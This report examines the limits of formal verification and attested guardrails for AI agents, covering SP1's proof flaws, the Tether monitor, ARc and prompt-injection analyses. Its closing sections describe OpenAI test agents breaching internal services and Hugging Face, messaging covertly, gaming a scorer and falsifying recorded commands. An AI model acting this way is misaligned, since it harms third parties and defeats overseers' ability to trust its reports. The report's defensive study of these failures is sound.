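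No row can meet both conditions. The theorem is therefore vacuous, meaning it is true only because its assumptions can never all hold. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would have accepted the same theorem about a circuit (a chip's set of equations) that always gave the wrong answer. Because the proof contained no "sorry", a search for unfinished work would not have found the flaw.

When the reviewers corrected the mistake, the intended theorem was easy to prove. SLTI's circuit had been right, and the mistake never put users at risk. But the old theorem didn't protect against future mistakes, because it would still have passed if a programmer had later broken the circuit.

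Theorems can also be vacuous in subtler ways. zkSecurity built a small example in which a circuit requires a message that no other table can send. The circuit is provably sound because no run satisfies its equations, but that also makes it useless. A completeness proof rules this out by showing that an honest run can satisfy the equations. In SLTI's case, the contradiction was in the wording of the theorem, so a reviewer would also have had to read the assumptions.

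### Loads compared with the wrong instruction

Load instructions copy data from memory into a register. LH copies two bytes and LW copies four, but Succinct wrote specifications in which both copy one byte. The theorems for LH, LW and their unsigned versions therefore compared each circuit with the wrong instruction.

An attempt to finish these proofs would probably have exposed the mistake, because a circuit that correctly reads two bytes should not match a specification that reads one. The wrong constant in libcrux also survived because nobody completed the check that would probably have exposed it. Gunton reports no fault in the load circuits themselves, which might have been correct but had not been proved so.

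Alex Hicks found the wrong specifications and the vacuous theorem through an audit with an AI agent. Hicks gave the agent the JALR fault as an example and had it list every theorem with its goal and assumptions, then judge whether each was reasonable under the RISC-V standard. Gunton thinks a manual review of the hypothesis lists would not have found either problem.

### A soundness flaw outside the proofs

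SP1 also had a soundness flaw in the same versions. To keep proofs short, SP1 splits a long run into pieces, proves each piece, and then proves that it checked the pieces. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026), the last stage lacked a consistency check, so a malicious prover could combine pieces that SP1's ordinary verifier would have rejected.

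Someone reported the flaw through Succinct's bug bounty. Nobody has demonstrated a full attack that proves arbitrary false statements, but the advisory rates the flaw as high severity and warns against relying on the obstacles to such an attack. Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0, along with the JALR flaw.

This flaw was in the proof system, which Succinct had openly assumed to be correct. The 51 good theorems remained true because they concern single instructions. But a user who relied on SP1 to show that a guardrail had run could have accepted a false proof even if all 62 theorems had been good. Here, readers could learn more about their risk from the declared assumptions than from the number of verified instructions.

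Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* describes an earlier critical vulnerability, in version 3 of SP1, which Succinct patched before any funds were at risk. Critics said the company should have been more open about it.

### Wording, testing and the rebuilt proofs

Gunton credits Succinct with stating its assumptions but says the announcement contained "significant misleading statements", partly from simplifying for a general audience and partly from errors in the proofs. Gunton recommends writing "soundness" where that is all anyone has proved, since most readers will take "correctness" to include completeness. When it launched the system for public use, Succinct made the even broader claim of "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints" in *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*.

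Other recommendations concern the proofs. A few theorems about the whole system would be easier to judge than dozens about its parts. The project should record which versions of SP1 and the RISC-V model it used, so readers can tell which software the proofs are about. The original project did not name its SP1 version. Developers should extract the equations and rebuild the proofs after every relevant change to the code. Before announcing a result, they should test the claims and have both an AI and a person new to the project review them.

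This advice seems sound, and most of it takes little work compared with writing the proofs. The certification tests already existed, and running them before the announcement could have revealed the JALR fault seven months before the review.

Even the project's own description was unreliable. Reservoir's *SP1 Lean*, the original project's page in an index of Lean packages, describes proofs that the equations accept correct executions and proofs that they reject incorrect ones. The review found only the second kind, known as soundness theorems.

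Succinct has since rebuilt the proofs. The new project's page in Reservoir, also titled *SP1 Lean*, reports soundness proofs for all the chips with no "sorry", and completeness proofs with five parts unfinished, including multiplication, division and shifts. The project also proves that the equations in its theorems match those extracted from SP1's Rust code, and it tests the Lean version against tables that SP1 generates.

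That answers much of the criticism. JALR's chip is not among the unfinished ones, so the rebuilt proofs should cover the kind of fault the original proofs missed. But a completeness theorem can have hypotheses too, and readers still need to check that these do not exclude awkward inputs. The developers state that they have not yet proved the zkVM correct end to end.

### Flaws in other zero-knowledge systems

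The largest survey of such flaws, *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), predates SP1 Hypercube. It covers 141 vulnerabilities, mostly from security audits, reported between 2018 and 2024.

| Where the flaw was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits, the equations for a particular computation | 99 | 70% |
| The proof system | 23 | 16% |
| The application around the proof | 13 | 9% |
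| The compiler that produces the equations | 6 | 4% |

Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 were missing or inadequate equations, the kind of mistake that would allow z = 300 in the addition example. Across all layers, 124 of the 141 flaws damaged soundness, 14 damaged completeness, and three could have revealed secrets. The survey included only critical and high-impact audit findings, which probably made completeness flaws look rarer than they are. Many of the circuits it covered were written by hand for one application. A zkVM reduces the risk of mistakes because developers can reuse its equations for any program, but a mistake in those equations can affect every program that runs on it.

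Wen and colleagues assembled 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, of which 28 were soundness bugs and nine were completeness bugs. Nine of the 37 were in SP1. Their testing tool then found 14 new bugs, all of which the developers have fixed. None was in SP1, but this is only slightly reassuring because the tool had found just two of SP1's nine known bugs.

Audits have also missed serious flaws. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested the same six zkVMs automatically and found eleven bugs in three of them. One, which earlier audits of RISC Zero had missed, earned a $50,000 bounty. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six zero-knowledge systems could accept false statements.

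*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) describes a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost the payment protocol Payy about $1.9 million. Payy's own circuit was correct; the bug was in the proof system beneath it. Two years earlier, Chaliasos and colleagues had found no publicly disclosed malicious attacks on such systems.

Verifying the zkVM would not remove the risk of compiler bugs. A zkVM proves that a compiled program ran, so if the compiler made a mistake, the proof can be valid for a program that differs from the source code people reviewed. Tan and colleagues collected 88 known compiler bugs, and test programs built to trigger them gave wrong outputs on SP1 in 48 cases.

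Existing programs rarely ran into these bugs by accident. The researchers compiled 13 programs from popular SP1 projects with both faulty and repaired compilers and found no difference in behaviour on any input they tried. Deliberate misuse was more feasible, since in 11 of 20 projects an AI agent found a change that looked like a routine improvement but triggered a known compiler bug. Most of these changes only made the program fail on a valid input, but in four cases the program produced a wrong output that SP1 would have proved. Someone who has read and approved a guardrail's source code would therefore also need to know which compiler built it.

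## Tether and proofs about the policy itself

Even a flawless zkVM can prove only that a guardrail ran, not that its policy is adequate. But if the policy is written in a precise language, people can prove some things mathematically about what it prevents. Researchers at Google and two American universities have done this for Tether, a guardrail for coding agents that run commands on Linux. They presented it in November 2026.

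### One command, two verdicts

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent with access to a company's inventory. The agent may read the inventory and upload status reports to GitHub, but it must not send the inventory there. It uploads a report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and uploads that file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the guardrail should allow the first and block the second.

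Tether handles each command as follows:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the real files and holds back any network request.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file.
3. It translates these into a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, copy and upload.
4. A monitor written in Lean checks each action against the policy.
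5. Tether keeps the file changes and releases the network requests only if the policy allows every action so far.

The monitor tracks a label for each file and network address, a label for everything the agent has seen, and whether the agent has administrator privileges. Confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A separate label marks data as Trusted or Untrusted.

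Let σ(f) be the label of file f, T the label of what the agent has seen, and ⊔ the operation that takes the stricter of two labels. When the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f). When the agent copies f, the copy gets at least the label σ(f). In the example, copying the inventory raises the report's label from Public to Sensitive, so a rule that allows only Public files to be uploaded blocks the second upload. The rule works just as well after ten copies, because each copy passes the label on.

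Without labels, this is much harder. Amazon's rule language Dogwood searches a log of past events, so its rules must describe each route the data could have taken. With three copy-like actions, covering every chain of up to four copies would take 120 patterns (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). A simpler Dogwood rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports.

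### Proofs for action sequences of any length

Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove four properties of the policy engine:

- Adding a permissive rule never overrides a rule that denies an action.
- If a policy requires another policy, no rule or exception can bypass the required one.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- An action that the monitor denies leaves the labels and privileges unchanged.

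These properties prevent surprises when people combine policies, but they also hold for a policy that allows everything. Checking whether a particular policy is any good requires a separate proof. The user specifies the policy, the starting state and a bad state that should never occur, and the theorem is that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, leads from the starting state to the bad state.

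A language model tries to write the proof or to find a sequence that reaches the bad state, and Lean checks the result. The model's mistakes therefore waste time but do not produce false assurance, as long as Lean works correctly.

A short proof shows that the agent never sees secret data, however many actions it takes, if T is at most Sensitive at the start. Only reading something on the computer or receiving something from the network can change T, and the policy allows these actions only if the data's label is at most Sensitive. T then becomes the stricter of its old value and the data's label, so it is still at most Sensitive. The same reasoning applies to every later action. Sistla and colleagues also proved that data labelled Secret at the start cannot reach the agent through copies.

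The policy in their experiments has 24 rules, plus lists of allowed hosts and exempt files. It is hard to tell what so many rules jointly prevent just by reading them. The researchers proved seven invariants, which are properties that hold throughout every allowed run. Each invariant depends on information that people supply.

| Invariant | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Secret data never reaches the agent | Labels |
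| An agent that has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data cannot gain privileges | Labels |
| The agent cannot change protected system files | Lists of protected and exempt files |
| An agent that has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data cannot change even exempt protected files, apart from caches | Labels and both lists |
| Secret data goes only to local hosts, and Sensitive data only to those and the application's own services | Labels and lists of hosts |
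| No data goes to a blocked host | List of blocked hosts |
| Where there is a list of approved hosts, the agent contacts only those, local hosts and the application's services | List of approved hosts |

In the published default policy, the list of blocked hosts is empty and the list of approved hosts contains a wildcard that matches every address, so the last two invariants are true but restrict nothing. SP1's theorem with impossible assumptions has a similar problem, but this one is easier to spot because anyone can see that a list is empty.

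### Labels, invariants and the sandbox

Any file that matches no labelling rule counts as Public and Trusted. If nobody labels a spreadsheet of customer names, the agent can upload it without breaking any invariant about confidential data. Choosing a file's level also requires judgment. The default rules label the Linux password hash file as Internal, so the invariant about Secret and Sensitive data does not protect it unless someone raises the label.

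The invariants may also omit something that matters. Tether tracks labels and not amounts, so it could not detect two $40 refunds on one purchase. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding counts of actions. They accept that no formal monitor can catch harm that lies purely in the meaning of what an agent writes. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program could insert a fault while every label remained correct.

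People often struggle to tell what a policy allows, even for ordinary cloud permissions. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that computes which requests a policy permits and describes them in readable form. On the hardest part of the user study, reviewers' accuracy rose from 39% to 93%. The tool helps people compare a policy with their intentions, but they still have to know what they intend.

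Tether's proofs also assume that the sandbox reports the agent's actions faithfully. The proofs are about abstract actions, and the code that derives these from system calls has not been proved correct. This code is cautious. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. But if the sandbox misses an action, a file may keep too low a label and the monitor may allow an upload it should block.

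The researchers tested this part instead of proving it. They generated random workflows whose correct abstract actions they knew in advance, carried them out with varied real commands, and compared the monitor's decisions and labels with the correct ones. They also had an AI agent try to get around Tether in ten tasks. Against the earliest version, 40% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers fixed the sandbox gaps that testing exposed, and by the third version no attacks succeeded.

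That fits the pattern in CompCert and libcrux, where most bugs were in unverified code next to the proofs. The final result also counts only the attack attempts that another language model classified as within Tether's scope.

The threat model assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent does and knows the policy, but cannot alter the monitor. The trusted computing base includes the operating system kernel, the tracing software, the file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime. Kernel attacks and sandbox escapes are out of scope.

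### Every attack within scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks, one on system administration and one on software engineering. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, testing auto mode both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| | Attacks blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
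| Auto mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

In the last row, a language model given the whole policy still applied it inconsistently, though it raised fewer false alarms than Tether. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for unrequested edits to protected files, which the researchers consider reasonable refusals. Another 17 occurred because the agent had opened protected files, for instance by searching the whole disk. Tether cannot tell whether the agent used the contents of files opened in such a search.

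Tether may perform worse in practice than these results suggest. The 344 attacks include only those whose actions Tether can model, and 199 of them pursue just four goals. The researchers also revised the policy's rules after seeing how each draft performed on the benchmark sessions, so the false-positive rate could well be higher on new tasks, though they say they used no information about the attacks when setting labels and lists for each task. Attacks are also rare in ordinary use. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, a false-positive rate of 4.7% would mean about 47 false alarms for each attack.

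The researchers also examined the replayable sessions outside this set and judged that 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require understanding the content. A stricter policy that forbids background programs and databases could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, but many useful tasks need both.

### Certificates for actions and skills

Other designs attach a proof to a single action or a reusable component. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) distinguishes semantic verification, which would show that an output is right about the world, from computational verification, which shows that it meets a stated specification. Koomullil attempts only computational verification. For each action an agent proposes, Lean checks written conditions that must hold before and after it.

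In a test on a small file system, this guardrail blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The guardrail blocked no legitimate destructive actions, such as deletions. But it missed the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance, because its written conditions did not cover the remaining attacks. Koomullil could see from the log which conditions needed extending, an advantage over a language model, whose mistakes are harder to trace.

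In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) aims to prove that a skill never exceeds the capabilities it declares, such as reading files or using the network. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Metere does not try to verify the language model and assumes that the surrounding software can intercept every tool call.

One of these methods checks every possible sequence of calls up to a fixed length. With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for anything undeclared, there are 11^8, or about 214 million, sequences of eight calls. A computer can check that many, but the number grows elevenfold with each extra call, so Tether's argument, which covers sequences of any length, is attractive. Staying within declared capabilities is also a modest requirement, because a skill that declares both file reading and network access could leak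 a file without exceeding either.

### From plain language to logic

Tether's policies are already in a formal language, but most organisations write their rules in ordinary prose. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark in their review, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. They also found that runtime monitors gave guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. Tether, which appeared after the review, gives guarantees over longer sequences for the properties it can express, but it does not overturn their wider finding that no approach combines sound and complete checks with scalability, accurate meaning and usefulness.

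Amazon offers a guardrail, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), that does the translation for its customers. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the approach in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues give detailed results in a later version of the paper. ARc works in two stages. Language models first turn a policy document into logical rules, which people can review and test. Later, when a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three language models separately translate the question and answer into facts P and a claim C. If their translations agree, a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, checks whether

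M, P ⊢ C

where M is the translated policy. If the policy and the facts together are enough to prove the claim, ARc marks the answer valid.

The solver is good at reasoning that language models can get wrong. In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season. The ordinary senior discount brings the price to $35.75 with tax, and two Claude models from 2025 accepted the answer "no". But the policy also lets visitors buy discounted credits, which reduce the senior discount but still lower the total to $35.34. The solver found this combination and showed that "no" does not follow from the policy.

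The solver cannot repair a wrong translation, because it never compares M with the original document. One airline's refund policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage makes exceptions, including for people the airline refused to board. ARc translated both passages as strict rules, so they contradicted each other for such a passenger, and the solver exposed the contradiction. If the translation had left out the exception, there would have been no contradiction, and the solver could have produced a proof, correct at every step, that the passenger was not entitled to a refund.

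Using three language models reduces mistakes in translating the answers, but ARc does not cross-check the policy itself this way. Models can also misread a text in the same way. The airline's document offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but does not make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway qualify, and only the airline can settle that.

### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues report that ARc exceeds 99% "soundness". They use the word unusually, to mean the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a guardrail that approved nothing would score 100%. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, without human review of the translated policies. Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, which gives a soundness of 99.4%.

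ARc approved only 179 answers, and ten of them (5.6%) were wrong. It recognised 14.9% of the valid answers. A comparison method had a language model judge each answer three times and approved the answer only if all three verdicts agreed. This method recognised 32.4% of the valid answers, and 7.6% of its approvals were wrong.

An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that operators want to know how often any request leads to a wrong approval. They also argue that a rejection is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. Both points are reasonable for a company managing its overall risk, but a customer who sees an answer marked valid would care more about the one-in-18 figure.

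In a small test of 62 items on the airline policy, human review removed both wrong approvals and raised the share of valid answers that ARc recognised from 25% to 45.5%. The review took several hours of work, and the reviewers had already used some of the test items during it.

Other research suggests that much of the difficulty is in the sentences themselves. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports removing 48.43% of the data from existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Its system then correctly translated 96.4% and 100% of the sentences in two strictly filtered sets. Translation seems close to solved for clear, self-contained rules, but an organisation cannot discard the unclear parts of its policy. On real laws, the system was limited mainly by a gap in the vocabulary of basic statements from which it builds formulas. Jackson also stressed choosing basic terms carefully.

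A translator can also check its own work by translating the result back. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, translate the result back into English, translate that into logic again, and use a formal tool to compare the two logical versions. They treat agreement as evidence of a faithful translation. It cannot be proof, because if the first step dropped an exception, the later steps would lack it too and the two versions would still agree. *FOL-Proof* (2026) lists systems that instead compare the English back-translation with the original text. This could reveal the missing exception, but if a language model or a similarity score makes the comparison, the final judgment is no longer a proof.

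### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof from files and refund rules to the effects of AI on the world. The proposed systems have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the chance that it will not. In Jackson's terms, this means writing down E and R for the outside world and proving that R follows. Tether does something similar for a very small world of files, labels and network addresses.

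Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson thinks that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to measure starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that one proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, singles out these two critiques as the most substantive.

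Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection and gave three answers. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. This guarantee can be weak. If ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Justifying the value of ε also requires evidence about the world.

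They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That may be true, but it might not help the verifier much, because the AI's own model could be inside a neural network that nobody can read.

Their remaining answer is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is probably the most persuasive of the three answers, and SP1's record supports it. Succinct had stated its assumption that the proof system was correct, and a serious flaw turned up in that system. But a stated assumption can still be false, as seL4's assumption about side channels is.

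The two sides agree more about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, and Dickson's objection concerns the physical world. Both sides could accept Tether's invariants as provable if people read them as statements about labels and recorded actions. The proponents' near-term goals include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A proof that a synthesiser's software rejects every sequence on a fixed list would be an ordinary proof about a program, but proving that an unlisted sequence is harmless would require biological knowledge that the critics say nobody has.

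Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifying an open-ended property, such as a chatbot never giving harmful advice, would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. They see this as a hard research problem that better AI will make easier. Hatfield-Dodds replies that verified software is no substitute for work on AI safety, and that anyone who built it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Tether partly avoids the competitiveness problem because it leaves the agent's model unchanged and proves properties only of the monitor around it.

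## Where an agent can fail behind a valid proof

Suppose a building firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, finds the matching purchase orders and calls a payment tool connected to the firm's bank. A guardrail in an enclave inspects every call to that tool. Ordinary code in the guardrail enforces three rules: the payee must be on the firm's list of approved suppliers, the amount must not exceed the purchase order, and any payment above $5,000 needs a manager's approval. The guardrail also uses a language model, hosted by another company, to check whether the invoice contains hidden instructions. Each payment comes with an attestation that identifies the guardrail's code and policy and includes a hash of the payment and the verdict.

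### Eight points where failure could enter

The firm is imaginary, and so are the failures in this part. In each of them, the attestation passes every check.

None of the three rules forbids paying an invoice twice. If a supplier sends a reminder and the agent pays again, the guardrail approves both payments, because each is within the purchase order. IronFleet's specification had the same gap, since it did not require servers to ignore repeated requests. A rule can also be wrong. If a clerk mistakenly enters the approval limit as $50,000, the guardrail will enforce that limit, and the policy hash in the attestation will match the firm's file.

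The language model may misclassify a hidden instruction as ordinary payment terms. The attestation then accurately records the model's verdict, even though that verdict is wrong.

The guardrail checks only calls to the payment tool. If the agent can also edit supplier records, it can change a supplier's bank details before paying. The payee will still be on the approved list, but the money will go to someone else.

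Facts can change between the check and the payment. Suppose a manager approves a $9,000 payment at 10:00, and the guardrail correctly confirms the approval at 10:01. The manager withdraws the approval at 10:05 because the goods are faulty, but the bank still sends the money at 10:10.

The payment tool might report that a payment failed when it went through, so the agent pays again. IronFleet's build tool similarly relied on a misleading report when it treated a prover crash as a successful proof. The company hosting the language model could also use a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

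The wrapper around the guardrail may have a bug. For example, it might treat a timeout from the language model as approval. The bug would be visible in the published code, but someone would have to notice it. libcrux had a similar problem, in which the wrapper around a verified decryption routine mishandled an error that the routine had reported correctly.

Someone who has extracted a signing key from the hardware can falsely attest that a guardrail ran. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on such keys, but a flaw in the proof system, like the one in how SP1 combined its proofs, might let a dishonest prover make the same false claim.

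Finally, the firm's auditor may see 400 valid attestations and stop comparing invoices with deliveries. The attestations contain no evidence that the goods arrived.

### Misleading text in an invoice

An enclave protects the guardrail's code from the machine's owner. It doesn't keep misleading text in an invoice from reaching the agent, because the agent is supposed to read invoices.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an agent asked to pay the invoice in the latest email from Bob. A prompt injection is text an attacker writes to make an agent follow instructions its user never gave. The paper compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and reads the same kinds of material but never obeys instructions in that material. The agent has "relative integrity" if an attacker could make the reference agent do everything they can make this agent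 do, possibly by using a different invoice.

| What the invoice contains | Relative integrity if the agent obeys |
|---|---|
| An ordinary bill | Holds |
| An instruction to change the payee to Mallory | Holds |
| An instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Fails |
| An instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards | Fails |

The test accepts the change of payee because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice simply listed Mallory as the payee. The weakness is in the plan, which allows payment to any payee an invoice lists, so the remedy is to change the plan or add a check.

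A list of approved payees is one such check. In Dongol's model of a banking benchmark, it blocks injected payments to unlisted accounts but not a second payment to a listed one. A stricter defence removes the payment tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, which blocks every injected payment but also prevents the agent from paying the real bill.

Dongol also covers a payment that goes out too late. If the user can cancel, a normal run might be

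task, pay(Bob, 100), cancel

An attacker who delays the payment changes this to

task, cancel, pay(Bob, 100)

Both runs contain the same instructions from the user and the same payment. A test that compared only these would miss the attack, so Dongol compares the whole sequence. A reference agent that honours the cancellation cannot produce the second sequence, so relative integrity fails.

The paper applies the same test to programs that run partly inside an enclave, assuming that the enclave's code is trustworthy but that the values it receives from outside may be false. In every program that Dongol proved secure, the enclave either checked each outside value against data the host could not change or did not use the value. Dongol treats agents and enclaves as parallel cases and does not study an agent inside an enclave, but the lesson seems to carry over. The firm's guardrail can check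 an invoice against the purchase order and the supplier list, provided the agent cannot change them, but it has nothing against which to check a claim such as "our bank details have changed".

Asking a language model to make that comparison can be risky. Dongol used recorded data from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts with prompts that contain secret access codes. One short input opened 43 accounts, which used 36 different access codes, because a model was deciding whether the code was right. Dongol chose these accounts as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often such defences fail. When ordinary software compared the access codes instead, that input no longer worked and the right codes still did. The invoice firm should likewise use ordinary software to compare bank details with its records.

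A proof checker has confirmed all of Dongol's findings except the Tensor Trust results, but the findings concern simplified models of the real systems that leave out side channels and how long actions take. Relative integrity also does not count bugs in the plan or in the enclave's code that occur whatever the attacker does, so an agent that always paid both Bob and Mallory would satisfy it.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

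OpenAI has documented two incidents from summer 2026 in unusual detail. Both involved agents that it was testing on cybersecurity tasks.

In the first, agents compromised an internal service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator rights over the service on June 26. The controls separating the agents from one another were insufficient because many workloads shared one credential for the service, and the service had an unknown flaw. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. The on-call staff traced the activity to the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

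OpenAI discovered the full compromise only after the agents overloaded the service on July 4. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and resumed the tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

The second incident began the next day, when agents regained access to the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face gives its own account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

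Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to trick the automatic scorer, so they were looking for clues in Hugging Face's systems about how it worked.

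Several controls were absent or insufficient:

- OpenAI had deliberately turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.
- The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic action reviews that OpenAI uses in its products.
- OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but shared services that the agents were allowed to use left an indirect route.
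- The people in charge of incident response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not realise its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20.

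### Two flaws from 2025

Dongol also analyses two published attacks that exploit disclosed flaws in Microsoft products. Neither has known victims. In EchoLeak, text in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal the user's data despite a list of permitted web addresses. In the other, text in a source file could make GitHub Copilot's agent run a command without asking the user, because the agent could change the settings that controlled approval.

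### Precedents and incidents compared

In the table, "observed" means the failure occurred in one of the two OpenAI incidents or in the events leading up to them. None of the agents involved had an attested guardrail, so the table shows where controls have failed, not how often agents fail behind valid proofs.

| Point of failure | Closest precedent in verified software | Has a public agent incident shown it? |
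|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong rule | IronFleet's specification ignored repeated requests | Observed: in May, agents exchanged messages using permissions they already had |
| Classifier error | None close | No, only tests; the classifiers were off at OpenAI |
| Route the guardrail does not see | lean-zip's archive reader had no theorem | Observed: a shared service led to the internet |
| Facts change after the check | Chapar let an old update overwrite a newer one | No, only a formal model |
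| False or misleading data from outside | IronFleet's build tool took a crash for success | Partly observed: some agents falsified their recorded commands; EchoLeak was a disclosed flaw |
| Flaw in the wrapper | libcrux's wrapper mishandled an error | Observed for a sandbox; disclosed flaw in GitHub Copilot's approvals |
| Broken hardware or proof system | SP1's flaw in combining proofs | No, but a proof-system bug cost the payment protocol Payy $1.9 million |
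| Reader expects too much | SP1's announcement went beyond its proofs | No |

A "no" in the last column is weak evidence that the failure is rare, because some failures are more likely to become public than others. A break-in at another company is hard to hide, but a firm that pays a false invoice may never find out, or may keep quiet about it.

### Would attested records have helped?

OPAQUE, the company behind TRACE, cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that organisations need attested records of which controls were in force. In the statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it adds that having a model's weights and controlling the infrastructure is not enough to prove that an approved model ran unmodified.

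A TRACE record from OpenAI's tests could have helped show which of the two models was running in each session. It could also have confirmed that the sandbox had loaded the intended settings. But OpenAI already knew that the classifiers were off, and its ban on direct internet access was in force when the agents found an indirect route. Evidence that the ban was active would have been accurate even though the ban was inadequate.

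A record would not have stopped the attack by itself. OpenAI already had evidence of trouble. In May, an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The monitoring alert followed in June, and the investigation in early July found the compromised service. Each time, the response was not enough to prevent what came next. An attested log would have been harder to alter, but somebody would still have had to recognise the danger and stop the tests.

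Enforcement could have done more. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged the tests as unsafe, and its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it checked. It also says the monitor it has since deployed, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI tested these systems after the event, on behaviour it already understood, and agents that knew about the monitor might have acted differently. Requiring a valid proof of guardrail execution before each test might also have stopped the run, but OpenAI would probably have exempted these tests, since it had turned the guardrails off on purpose.

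Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Even as evidence, a record can be wrong from the start. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated (roughly 90 of 1,300), where the recorded command was not the one that ran. The agents were trying to fool a check they wrongly believed the scorer would make. OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. A hash would have protected a false entry just as well as a true one. A gateway that logged commands before they reached the agent's machine could have had the same problem, because it would not have recorded what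 the machine then did.

It is also unclear whether a record would have helped Hugging Face during the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible. The agents were using other people's credentials and had no reason to attach a record to their requests. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to an OpenAI model by comparing stolen credentials and other traces.

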